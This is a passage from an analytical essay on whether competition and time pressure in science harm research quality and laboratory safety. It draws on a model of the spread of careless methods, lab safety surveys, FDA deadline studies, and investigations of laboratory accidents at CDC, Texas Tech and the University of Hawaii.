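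In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer. Those in the competitive version also got a 70 pence bonus if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent, so lying could help them win. In another, a group of 25 people competed for £10 in a tedious task, and each then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

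Competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations on average, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. The results also depended heavily on the design. Competition clearly worsened behaviour in four of the experiments and clearly improved it in one. Based on the spread of the results, the true effect would be an improvement in roughly three designs out of ten. Competition had no clear effect overall in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

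Experiments in which strangers play online for small prizes may not show how scientists behave. A permanent post is worth far more than a £10 prize, so scientists could be much more tempted to break rules. But they also have reputations to protect and colleagues who know them, while the players were anonymous. The experiments make it hard to argue that competition corrupts people in general, though they did not test the effects of competing for a career over many years.

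### How careless methods can spread without pressure

Surveys and experiments test whether people change their behaviour under pressure. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that rewarding publication can lower standards even if nobody changes their behaviour. In their model, as in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, newcomers copy successful scientists, but nobody can be scooped and success depends mainly on the number of papers. The number of papers seems to matter in real hiring too. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had 22. If careless methods produce papers faster, a committee that counts papers will tend to hire careless people without meaning to, even if none of the people it hires cheat.

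Smaldino and McElreath's model contains 100 laboratories, each of which puts an amount of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, into avoiding mistakes. At each step a laboratory starts a new study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*

so more careful laboratories start fewer studies. If *W* is the chance that a laboratory detects an effect that really exists, the chance that it reports an effect that doesn't exist is

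*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*)

The model assumes that one new hypothesis in ten is true and that journals publish new findings only when they are positive. The table shows the results of these equations for three levels of effort, with *W* fixed at 0.8.

| Effort | Studies started in 100 steps | Chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false | Papers in 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
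|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 27% | 25.6 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

At each step of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with occasional small changes. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75 and ran the simulation for a million steps. Effort fell and false findings multiplied. Adding replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even though a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned by publishing it.

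In this model, laboratories close because they are old, not because they publish little. A laboratory head who has secure money, doesn't count papers and never feels pressured can therefore keep working carefully, at an effort of 75, until she retires. But a laboratory with an effort of 10 publishes more than three times as much, and new laboratories will mostly copy that one, so standards in the field fall even though hers do not.

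The head of one of those new laboratories may feel no pressure either. In a survey like the Dutch one, she would report little publication pressure and, if she believes the methods she learned are sound, perhaps no questionable practices. With enough people like her in a field, a survey would show only a weak association between pressure and conduct, even if the rewards for publishing had caused the field's poor methods. The modest odds ratio of 1.22 may therefore understate the effect of those rewards.

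The same reasoning could explain away any weak result, so the theory needs evidence of its own. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24% and had not risen despite repeated warnings from statisticians. We might expect such low power if small, cheap studies help careers, but it could also arise because large studies are expensive and many researchers misunderstand power. The model also predicts that power will decline, but the reviews show no change, perhaps because standards were already about as low as peer reviewers would tolerate. Smaldino and McElreath concede that the evidence doesn't show how much is due to researchers deliberately responding to incentives and how much to selection.

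Unsafe habits would probably spread more slowly than weak statistics. In the table, the laboratory with the least effort publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It starts only 1.6 times as many studies, but each study is more than five times as likely to give a publishable result. Skipping a safety precaution saves time but does not make a positive result more likely. A laboratory that cuts a twelve-month project to eleven months by skipping precautions could publish about 9% more than its neighbours, but one serious accident might reduce its output by more than that.

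## Whether haste that lowers quality also lowers safety

Studies of haste in science mostly deal with the quality of results. Hill and Stein modeled how good a project is when a scientist stops working on it, Tiokhin and colleagues studied sample sizes, and Fanelli and colleagues studied retractions and duplicated images. None of them counted injuries, so their studies don't test whether scientists save some of the time by cutting back on precautions (premise 3) or whether much of the harm falls on people who did not choose the risk (premise 4).

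### Good results and safe work

The quality of a result is how likely it is to be correct, and how precise and complete it is. The safety of the work is how unlikely it is that doing it will hurt anyone. Both usually take time, so haste can lower both, but a decline in one does not by itself show a decline in the other.

Quality and safety sometimes go together. A virus that gets into a cell culture spoils the experiment and may also infect the person handling the dish, so careful handling protects both the experiment and the person.

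In much of chemistry, the quality of the work and its safety are unrelated. The reagent tert-butyllithium, for example, catches fire in air. If a chemist handles it carelessly but has no accident, the product is the same as a careful chemist's, and readers will trust the paper just as much. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, cite a check of 726 chemistry journals by Grabowski and Goode, who found that only 8% required authors to mention safety. Grabowski and Goode also found 107 mentions of 11 hazardous compounds, including tert-butyllithium, but only one article that included a warning.

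Steps that improve the quality of research can also make it less safe. One common type of clean bench keeps dust off a sample by blowing filtered air across it towards the worker, which is dangerous if the sample is infectious. A larger sample size makes a study of a dangerous virus more reliable, but somebody has to handle the virus more often.

Haste can therefore reduce danger by ending the work sooner. In the earlier example, a scientist with no rival stopped after 12.0 months and a winner-take-all racer after 6.7. If every month carries the same risk of an accident, the racer's project is 44% less dangerous. Her monthly risk would have to rise by more than three-quarters to make it more dangerous than the lone scientist's. If the loser keeps 80% of the credit, which is closer to what Hill and Stein measured, a racer stops after 10.7 months, and a 12% rise in monthly risk is enough to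 cancel the benefit of stopping sooner. But a race also means that two laboratories do the same hazardous work. The two winner-take-all racers together spend 13.4 months on it, compared with the lone scientist's 12.0.

### Why skipped precautions usually go unpunished

Another laboratory can correct a poor result by repeating the work, which takes some time and money, but nobody can undo a death or retrieve a virus that has spread outside the building. David's defence of rapid disclosure, that other people can discard the unreliable findings, therefore does not apply to accidents.

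Accidents are also rare, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose that skipping a precaution adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident to each project. A laboratory that skips it on 20 projects has a 98% chance of avoiding such an accident. Its members will probably conclude that the precaution was a waste of time. But if 100 laboratories do the same, we should expect about two serious accidents.

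The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured people as free to do their work in many ways within three limits. Past the first, the organisation runs out of money; past the second, the work becomes more than people will put up with; and past the third, an accident can happen. Managers cut costs to stay clear of the first limit, and workers find easier ways to do things to stay clear of the second. Both changes tend to move the work towards the third. People notice money and effort every day, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident. Backup protections make this even harder to judge, because a chemist who stops wearing gloves may notice no difference until the fume hood fails as well.

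On this account, work can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of the paper, adds that in practice people never follow rules to the letter. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident and blame whoever broke it.

If Rasmussen is right, a priority race would work like pressure to cut costs, with credit in place of money. Each shortcut would seem harmless, and the team might well keep using it after the race was over. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift toward unsafe practice in a computer simulation, so the account is at least internally consistent, but a simulation can't show that laboratories behave this way.

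Safety practices can also weaken without a race. The University of Virginia's chemical engineering department set up a safety programme more than 30 years ago, after a near miss involving a graduate student working alone with toxic chemicals. The department had no major accident afterwards. As the professors who had backed the programme left, their successors put less effort into keeping it up to date, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*. Meanwhile, the department grew from 8 professors to more than 20 and took on new kinds of hazardous research.

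### What researchers say about time and safety

The best-known survey of laboratory safety dates from 2012. The University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety commissioned it, and the publisher of *Nature* helped launch it. About 2,400 scientists responded, mostly in the United States and Britain. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, reprinted from *Nature* in January 2013, reported the early results. About 86% of respondents thought their laboratories were safe places to work. But just under half had been injured at work, mostly in minor ways, and 30% had seen an injury that needed medical attention.

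The scientists named "time and hassle" and "apathy" as the biggest barriers to improving safety. Nearly one in five said that safety rules had made their laboratory less productive. Among senior scientists, 36% put safety above everything else in the laboratory, compared with 12% of junior scientists.

These answers support part of premise 3. Many scientists believe that precautions take time, and some put other things ahead of safety. But "time and hassle" could reflect competition with a rival, a thesis deadline or impatience, and the reported results do not distinguish them. The safety consultant Neal Langerman said that the respondents who blamed safety rules for lost productivity were wrong. He may be right, since an accident or a botched procedure also wastes time. But, as with the fear of being scooped, the belief can affect behavior even if it is mistaken, because a scientist who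 thinks a precaution is slow will be tempted to skip it.

The sample was not random. The organisers emailed research leaders and people who had registered on *Nature*'s website, and encouraged the leaders to pass the survey on to their staff. Scientists who care about safety were probably more likely to answer nearly 100 questions about it.

Schröder and colleagues compared researchers in universities, government and industry in 2016. Ménard and Trant report these figures from their study:

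| What researchers said they did | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed the risks of their work | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

In the same study, 15% of researchers thought safety regulations interfered with productivity and 23% thought they impeded discovery.

The comparison with industry is awkward for the argument about competition. Companies race each other too, and a late product can cost them a lot of money, yet their researchers reported the most precautions. Competition evidently doesn't have to wear precautions away if somebody insists on them. The 2012 survey points the same way. Almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved form to assess risks, as their national safety regulator requires, compared with a quarter of Americans.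 British and American scientists compete for priority in the same journals, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the gap. (A completed form doesn't prove that anyone worked more safely, of course.)

Toughness may affect safety as much as hurry does, because someone who takes pride in risk will skip precautions even when there is plenty of time. In the 1840s the chemist Justus von Liebig told his new student August Kekulé that to become a chemist "you have to ruin your health", and Ménard and Trant think many chemists still regard injuries as part of the job.

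The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on safety in academic chemistry, describes students who keep working to avoid being scooped, and quotes one who said that "time is thesis". It also claims there is evidence that such pressure can cause injuries, but the research it cites is about repetitive strain and the load on people's backs, not fires and explosions.

### Who gets hurt

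Junior scientists spend more time near the hazards than their supervisors do. In the 2012 survey, more than half of the junior scientists worked over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with one-fifth of the senior ones. Ménard and Trant cite a study of Iowa State University, where student employees were the victims in a third of injury reports from 2001 to 2014.

This supports premise 4 only in part, because whether the harm is external depends on who chose the risk. A student who skips the safety goggles to finish her own thesis has accepted a risk to herself, and she may get much of the credit. If her supervisor gives her a dangerous job without training her for it, the harm is external. Injury records rarely show who chose the risk. Students also depend on their supervisors for money and a degree, so a risk that a student seems to choose may not be freely chosen.

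Bechtold (2018) reports Schröder's finding that students had fewer accidents, both minor and major, when the head of the laboratory was actively engaged. Engaged supervisors may prevent accidents, or students may admit to fewer when they are closely watched. In the Dutch survey, neglecting junior colleagues was among the most common lapses associated with publication pressure. Pressure could therefore endanger students by taking up their supervisors' attention, though nobody has traced the whole sequence from pressure to neglect to injury.

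Many laboratory accidents may have nothing to do with priority. Hellman, Savage and Keefe examined 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984. They found that 81% happened in teaching laboratories, where people aren't trying to make discoveries, and 13% in research laboratories. The study is old and includes injuries from pipetting chemicals by mouth. Teaching laboratories also generally use milder reagents, so research may still account for more of the serious harm.

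These figures also leave out patients, research subjects and neighbours, the people with the least say in how fast a laboratory works.

### Why nobody has linked competition to accident rates

As of 2020, no study had shown whether scientists who face more competition have more or fewer accidents. Ménard and Trant found no comprehensive record of how often accidents happen in academic laboratories. They also found no research on whether accidents recur in the same departments, or on how researchers' skills and attitudes affect accidents. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

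Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to tell from accident records whether competition makes laboratories less safe. Between 2001 and 2018 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, recorded 120 accidents in academic research laboratories, or about seven a year. Suppose that one laboratory in 1,000 has a serious accident each year and that fierce competition raises the rate by half. A researcher would then need a year of records from roughly 78,000 laboratories under fierce competition and as many under little competition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

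Near misses are more common, but people often don't report them. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25% to 38% of laboratory workers had been involved in an accident or injury that they never reported to their supervisor. When the University of Virginia department made reporting easier and asked for even minor incidents, reports rose from about three a year to between three and five a month. The department had probably become safer, even though it was receiving at least 12 times as many reports. Reporting also takes time, so the most hurried laboratories could report the fewest incidents.

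### Deadlines for approving drugs

Better evidence on haste and harm comes from drug regulation, where there are public records of both deadlines and safety problems. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for urgently needed drugs; for others, it was originally twelve months and later ten. Missing too many deadlines could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars.

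In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its officials added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

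Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so misclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

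A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Once the law applied, an urgently needed drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. The study then compared 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. If other drugs had a 5% chance of a warning, these drugs would have a chance of about 15%.

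Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues also made a comparison with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the deadlines existed, with a similar result. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his own agency, but Carpenter's earlier data had contained real mistakes.

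Later evidence makes the link more believable. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surged in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, even where no rule set a deadline. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8% or so expected from an even spread. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The approval date itself does not make a drug more dangerous, so rushed review could explain the pattern, but regulators might also choose to push doubtful cases through before a holiday.

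The regulators were under schedule pressure, not in a priority race, but in both situations the effects of delay are easier to see than the effects of haste. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline and that the penalty comes quickly, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and emerge slowly, if at all. Similarly, a scientist learns at once of losing a race but usually never learns what a skipped precaution would have prevented. The drug studies also support premise 4 more directly than the laboratory surveys do, because the patients who took the drugs had no say in how quickly regulators approved them.

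A similar study of laboratories would be harder, because scientists in a race seldom know their deadline. Researchers would have to identify which teams had close rivals, as Hill and Stein did in structural biology, and then match those teams to injury records, which universities mostly don't keep.

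## What laboratory accident investigations say about schedule and productivity pressure

Injury records are too sparse to show whether competition causes accidents, but investigators have examined a few accidents closely. Their reports describe what people did and sometimes how long they took, though it is harder to establish why they did it.

Pressure can enter an account of an accident in three ways. Investigators may name it as a contributing cause. They may mention that people were busy or in a hurry without saying that this made a difference. Or journalists and other commentators may add it later. The distinction matters because a story about a rushed scientist is easy to believe, and people retelling it may present a circumstance as a cause.

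Three American accidents have detailed public reports: a virus mix-up at a government influenza laboratory in 2014, an explosion at Texas Tech University in 2010, and another at the University of Hawaii in 2016. The investigators did not report a race with another team in any of the three.

### The influenza laboratory

On 17 January 2014 a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put several bird flu viruses into cultures of dog kidney cells. One was H9N2, which usually causes only mild disease in poultry. Two were strains of H5N1, which kills poultry and can be very dangerous to people. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture, and nobody noticed. In March the laboratory sent a sample to government poultry researchers in Georgia, who gave it to chickens. The chickens died, which was unexpected with H9N2, and on 23 May the researchers told CDC that they had found H5N1.

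CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) reconstructs the timing of the work from electronic card reader records. By the scientist's account, the work had three steps: putting the H9N2 into its cells, disinfecting the cabinet, and putting the two H5N1 strains into theirs. Each step takes half an hour, so the whole job needs at least 90 minutes. The scientist last opened the virus freezer at 10:54 and signed out of the suite at 11:45, and those 51 minutes also had to include a shower and a change of clothes. The scientist admitted hurrying to get to a laboratory meeting at noon.

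This is unusually good evidence that somebody saved time on a precaution, because card-reader records don't depend on anyone's memory. But they can't show which step the scientist shortened. The scientist had kept no notes of the procedure and, almost six months later, could not recall the details of the day. The scientist described handling the H9N2 first, which would not explain the contamination. The investigators thought the scientist might have had both viruses in the cabinet at once, or might have handled the H5N1 first and not disinfected properly afterwards. Disinfection is an obvious step to shorten, since it produces no data, but the investigators could not establish exactly how the contamination happened.

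The noon meeting was the immediate reason for the hurry, but staff at every level, up to the director of the influenza division, also told the investigators about a heavy workload. The division was under "substantive pressure to generate data" for a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on vaccines in February, for which it usually supplied between half and three-quarters of the data. This was schedule pressure from a public health meeting, and nobody at CDC stood to lose credit to a rival by taking another 40 minutes.

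The CDC investigators named workload as a cause of the contamination, though not a leading one, and mentioned the noon meeting only as a circumstance. The report's executive summary gives two likely reasons for the contamination, that the scientist did not follow best practice and that the team had no approved written procedure for the work. The full list of contributing factors also includes the division's heavy workload, and the investigators recommended that the division set priorities and drop less important tasks. The media statement issued the same day (CDC, 2014) gives the two reasons from the summary but omits the workload.

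Journalists gave haste much more prominence than the CDC's report did. A Reuters story, excerpted in KFF's *CDC Scientist Rushed Through Lab Procedures, Accidentally Contaminated Bird Flu Samples*, opened with the rush to the meeting and treated it as the trigger for the accident. Akst wrote in *Haste Caused CDC Bird Flu Contamination?* that overwork and hurry "likely contributed to the mistake". The trade magazine Safety+Health's *Scientist delayed reporting bird flu cross-contamination in lab incident, CDC finds* said the scientist contaminated the samples by hurrying and ignoring best practice. *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays*, from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, stayed closer to the CDC's report. It presented the failure to follow best practices and the lack of a procedure as the main findings, and mentioned the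 rush and the workload further down as things the investigators had heard.

The journalists may have been right, but it would help to know how long this scientist usually took. The investigators compared the 51 minutes with the time the procedure requires, not with the scientist's usual time. If the scientist also finished in under an hour on quiet days, habit explains the accident better than the noon meeting does. The investigators evidently did not assume the lapse was limited to one bad morning, because they recommended testing everything the scientist had prepared over the previous year.

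Hurry also can't explain the delay in reporting after the chickens died, which came from a misunderstanding of the rules. The team leader confirmed the contamination on 23 May but did not tell the branch chief until 23 June, and CDC's senior managers heard about it only on 9 July. Another team at CDC went on using the contaminated material for a month. The team leader had thought a report unnecessary because the virus had never left high-security laboratories, and had worried mainly that a colleague in Georgia had wasted resources.

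In another accident at CDC that summer, a laboratory may have passed live anthrax bacteria to colleagues who were working with less protection. According to CIDRAP, the laboratory had used a method that may not have killed the bacteria. CIDRAP's brief account does not mention hurry.

### Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech was stirring an explosive powder when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes what led up to the explosion.

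The student was in his fifth year and was mentoring a first-year student. They were making a new compound, a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate, for a project on detecting explosives. So far they had made between 50 and 300 milligrams at a time. Testing the compound fully would take several such batches, and they worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams.

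The two professors in charge had told some students not to make more than 100 milligrams and expected senior students to pass this on. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. The two students did not ask the professors about making more, and no written rule required them to.

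Saving time is one possible explanation, because one synthesis is quicker than many. One of the tests involves dropping a weight on samples from different heights to see whether they explode. Each drop uses 15 to 20 milligrams. After the accident, the professors limited batches to 50 milligrams. If a full test took 30 drops (an invented figure), it would use up to 600 milligrams, which would require as many as a dozen batches under the new limit.

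But saving time doesn't explain why the batch was so large. The other two tests that the CSB describes need about 20 milligrams or less each, so all three together would use well under 1 gram. Unless the students planned a great many repeats, they made more than ten times what they needed. Making a single batch also had a scientific purpose, since results from one batch are easier to compare. Wanting better data can lead people into danger even when they aren't in a hurry. The injured student had broken up the clumps to get particles of uniform size and taken off his goggles, and the powder exploded after he came back to stir it "one more time".

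The text of the CSB's case study does not mention deadlines or pressure to publish or be productive. Its main findings are about safety management. Nobody had properly assessed the dangers of the work. The university had modelled its safety programme on a federal rule about exposure to harmful chemicals, which did little to address explosions. It had not always recorded earlier accidents, and the Department of Homeland Security, which funded the project, had set no safety conditions specific to the work. The student was in his fifth year and may well have wanted to finish his doctorate, but it would be speculation to say that this led to the explosion.

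Two details come closer to showing productivity pressure. Some professors felt that safety inspections inhibited their research, and the group's weekly meetings dealt mainly with results and only a little with how students obtained them. This suggests that results came before safety, but a group can have those priorities without being in a hurry.

Ignorance of the limit is not a complete explanation either. About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor who heard about it immediately divided the material into smaller, safer amounts. The student who was later injured saw this, so he had some reason to suspect that 10 grams was too much. He could have asked, and in that sense he accepted a risk, whatever his reasons.

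The accident also stopped work on explosives at every university in the project, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months at others. In the earlier model, a racer has less reason to prevent an accident that would close every laboratory than one that would close only hers. The universities in this project were partners, not rivals, but their shutdown shows that an accident at one laboratory can stop work at all of them, and that the laboratory responsible may not lose the most time.

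### Hawaii

The investigators of an explosion at the University of Hawaii came closer to blaming competition. On 16 March 2016 a postdoctoral researcher lost part of her right arm when a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded as she switched off its pressure gauge. She was using the gases to feed bacteria that make a raw material for bioplastics. The university commissioned a two-volume report on the accident, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016).

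In the first volume, the investigators list several underlying problems that the accident revealed. The first is a drive to get results, which they trace to "real and perceived pressures" to publish papers and to win and keep funding. The others are that researchers constantly change their procedures and that many do not see highly hazardous work as high risk. Taken alone, this passage seems to name publication pressure as a cause.

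However, the investigators were writing about academic laboratories in general, and they gave no evidence that such pressure had affected this one. They reported no deadline, rival or expiring grant. A European bioplastics company and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work, and the investigators criticised both for not asking for a risk analysis. In the second volume, which contains the recommendations, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety identifies the root cause as a failure to recognise how dangerous a tank of explosive gas is. The volume's main text does not blame pressure to publish or win funding.

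The Hawaii investigators also wrote that in research the experimental outcome often overrides concern about risk, and that the explosion at Texas Tech and a fatal laboratory fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, were similar in this respect. They had not investigated the Texas Tech explosion themselves, and the CSB had not mentioned any pressure for results when it explained that accident.

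Thrift and convenience seem to explain the events in the laboratory better than haste does. The original plan had one line for oxygen and another for the other two gases. To streamline the work and use the gas more economically, the postdoc and her supervisor decided to mix all three in one 50-litre tank, which would hold about three days' supply. The manufacturer sold the tank for compressed air and warned buyers not to put flammable gases in it. Another postdoc in the same room avoided storing a large amount of explosive gas by mixing the gases as they flowed. That method wasted gas, though, and the injured postdoc's task was to reduce the waste.

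She had seen the danger at first. In October 2015, soon after arriving from Britain, she wrote notes for a meeting with her supervisor, asking whether they should keep oxygen below the level at which the mixture could explode, whether a mixture that was safe on a small scale would be safe on a larger one, and whether she should write a risk assessment. The investigators found no answers, and she did not raise such questions in her notes again. It is unclear whether pressure explains this. Her supervisor may have been too busy to reply, but had asked her about safety before hiring her, which the investigators praised as good and uncommon practice. As a newcomer, she might also simply have deferred to a well-known expert.

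Another chance came the day before the explosion, when she pressed the button on the gauge of a much smaller vessel holding the same kind of mixture and heard a cracking sound. The dishes inside were singed and broken. Her supervisor told her not to use that vessel again, but the next day she filled the big tank, which had the same type of gauge. Investigators later found the small vessel under pressure with bacteria growing inside, so somebody had refilled it too.

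The UC Center for Laboratory Safety blamed familiarity for this reluctance to stop. People tend to think a hazard is less risky if they have chosen it, feel able to control it and know it well, so experienced researchers grow complacent. We might expect the same reluctance if the laboratory had been in a race, because a proper investigation could have taken weeks. The investigators gave CDC's accidents as further examples of complacency, including the accidental shipment of dangerous flu virus. Reuters had attributed that shipment to a scientist rushing to a meeting.

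### What the reports reveal about oversight and victims

All three reports contain much more about weak oversight than about hurry. That supports premise 5, that rules and colleagues do not make up for the risks people take. A safety inspector visited the Hawaii laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already there, and noted only paperwork problems. Inspectors at Texas Tech often found violations, but laboratories often did not correct them, and the university's safety office had no power to close a laboratory. At CDC, the scientist and the team leader had both completed the required online training, which did not cover a situation like theirs. This evidence is one-sided, because investigators do not report on accidents that inspectors prevented.

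The accidents give mixed support to premise 4, that much of the harm falls on people who did not decide to take the risk. The Texas Tech student had helped choose the size of the batch that injured him. In Hawaii, the postdoc and her supervisor chose the tank together, but only she was hurt. The explosion also damaged neighbouring laboratories and hallways. The CDC accident is the clearest example of risk to people who had no say in it. The researchers in Georgia and the second team at CDC worked with H5N1 without knowing it, but their laboratories were secure enough for the virus, and CDC knows of nobody who was exposed to it.

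### Why investigators may miss pressure, and why hindsight may invent it

A report that does not mention pressure is only weak evidence that there was none. Investigators look for departures from normal good practice, so they may overlook pressure that everyone in the building feels all the time. Pressure also leaves few traces. The Texas Tech students did not date their laboratory notebooks, so nobody could use them to check whether work had sped up before the explosion. In Hawaii, the injured researcher, who could best say whether she had felt hurried, was not available for interview when the investigators visited.

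Witnesses may also keep quiet about pressure. Merton thought scientists were ashamed of wanting to be first, and a student who depends on a professor for a degree has another reason not to complain about being pushed.

Investigators also write to prevent the next accident, so they concentrate on what somebody can change. The CSB addressed its recommendations to the federal workplace safety regulator, the American Chemical Society and Texas Tech, none of which could do much about how scientists earn credit. CDC could reduce its own staff's workload, and of the three groups of investigators, only CDC's named workload as a contributor to the particular accident. With so few cases, that may be a coincidence.

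People involved in an accident can also have reasons to overstate the role of pressure. Someone who has made a serious mistake may prefer to say they were rushed than that they were careless, and managers may prefer to blame a workload that somebody else imposed. At CDC, staff from the scientist to the division director all described the workload to investigators, and all had some interest in that explanation, though their accounts may still have been true.

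Hindsight also makes ordinary facts look significant. Scientists often hurry to meetings, but we hear about it only when something goes wrong. If a laboratory's staff hurry on half of all working days, half of its accidents will happen on those days even if hurrying is harmless. If hurrying doubles the risk, the share rises to two-thirds. Investigators would need about 70 accidents to have an 80% chance of telling these possibilities apart, and would also need to know how often staff hurried on days without accidents.

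The time a missing precaution would have taken helps show whether hurry contributed to a particular accident. At CDC the full procedure would have taken about 40 minutes more, so the noon meeting is a plausible reason for cutting it short. At Texas Tech, keeping to small batches would have added days of work, but asking a professor would have taken minutes and putting on goggles a few seconds. In Hawaii, reading the tank's instructions would have taken a few minutes, while stopping all work after the smaller explosion would have caused a real delay. Hurried people also skip quick precautions, but in those cases we need better evidence that hurry was the reason.

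The Hawaii investigators thought an explosion "was bound to occur", because the mixture can ignite with a fiftieth of the energy in the weakest static shock a person can feel. If they were right, anyone who kept using that tank would eventually have had an explosion, however slowly they worked. In the CDC accident, by contrast, taking the full 90 minutes and disinfecting the cabinet would probably have kept the two viruses apart.

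In the table, "none reported" means that the investigators did not describe a race, but they may not have looked for one.

| Accident | Source of pressure | What the investigators wrote | Priority race |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC influenza laboratory, 2014 | A noon meeting, and data due for a WHO vaccine meeting | Named heavy workload as a contributing factor; mentioned the noon meeting as a circumstance | None reported; a public health meeting set the date |
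| Texas Tech, 2010 | None identified | Nothing about deadlines or productivity; the Hawaii investigators later added a drive for results | None reported |
| University of Hawaii, 2016 | Publishing and funding, in academic laboratories generally | Listed pressure as a general problem, without evidence that it affected this laboratory | None reported |

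## The race to clone the insulin gene, where rivals treated the same safety rules differently

Between 1976 and 1978, three American teams raced to make bacteria produce insulin as the federal government introduced safety rules for the work. One team broke a rule, another followed the rules and lost time, and the third used a method that the strictest rules did not cover. The race therefore helps test premise 5, that rules and colleagues do not offset the risks hurried scientists take.

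At the time, people with diabetes injected animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions. In May 1976 the drug company Eli Lilly held a meeting attended by several teams that were already planning to clone the human insulin gene, according to *100, 100*, an account by the diabetes charity JDRF. Publishers Weekly's review of *Invisible Frontiers*, Stephen Hall's history of the race, names three contenders: Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard; William Rutter and Howard Goodman's team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF); and a team at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, funded by a new company called Genentech.

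The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) mentioned lucrative contracts with drug companies as well as a likely Nobel Prize as rewards, so it is hard to separate the rivals' wish for priority from their wish for money.

### The 1976 guidelines

To clone a gene, scientists join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into bacteria, which copy the gene as they multiply. They generally used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and make people ill. In 1974 a committee of leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines for all the recombinant DNA work it supported.

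The guidelines required two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to spread to other bacteria. Scientists could use a plasmid only after NIH had certified it, and by January 1977 NIH had certified just two for experiments with mammalian genes.

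### San Francisco: using a plasmid too early

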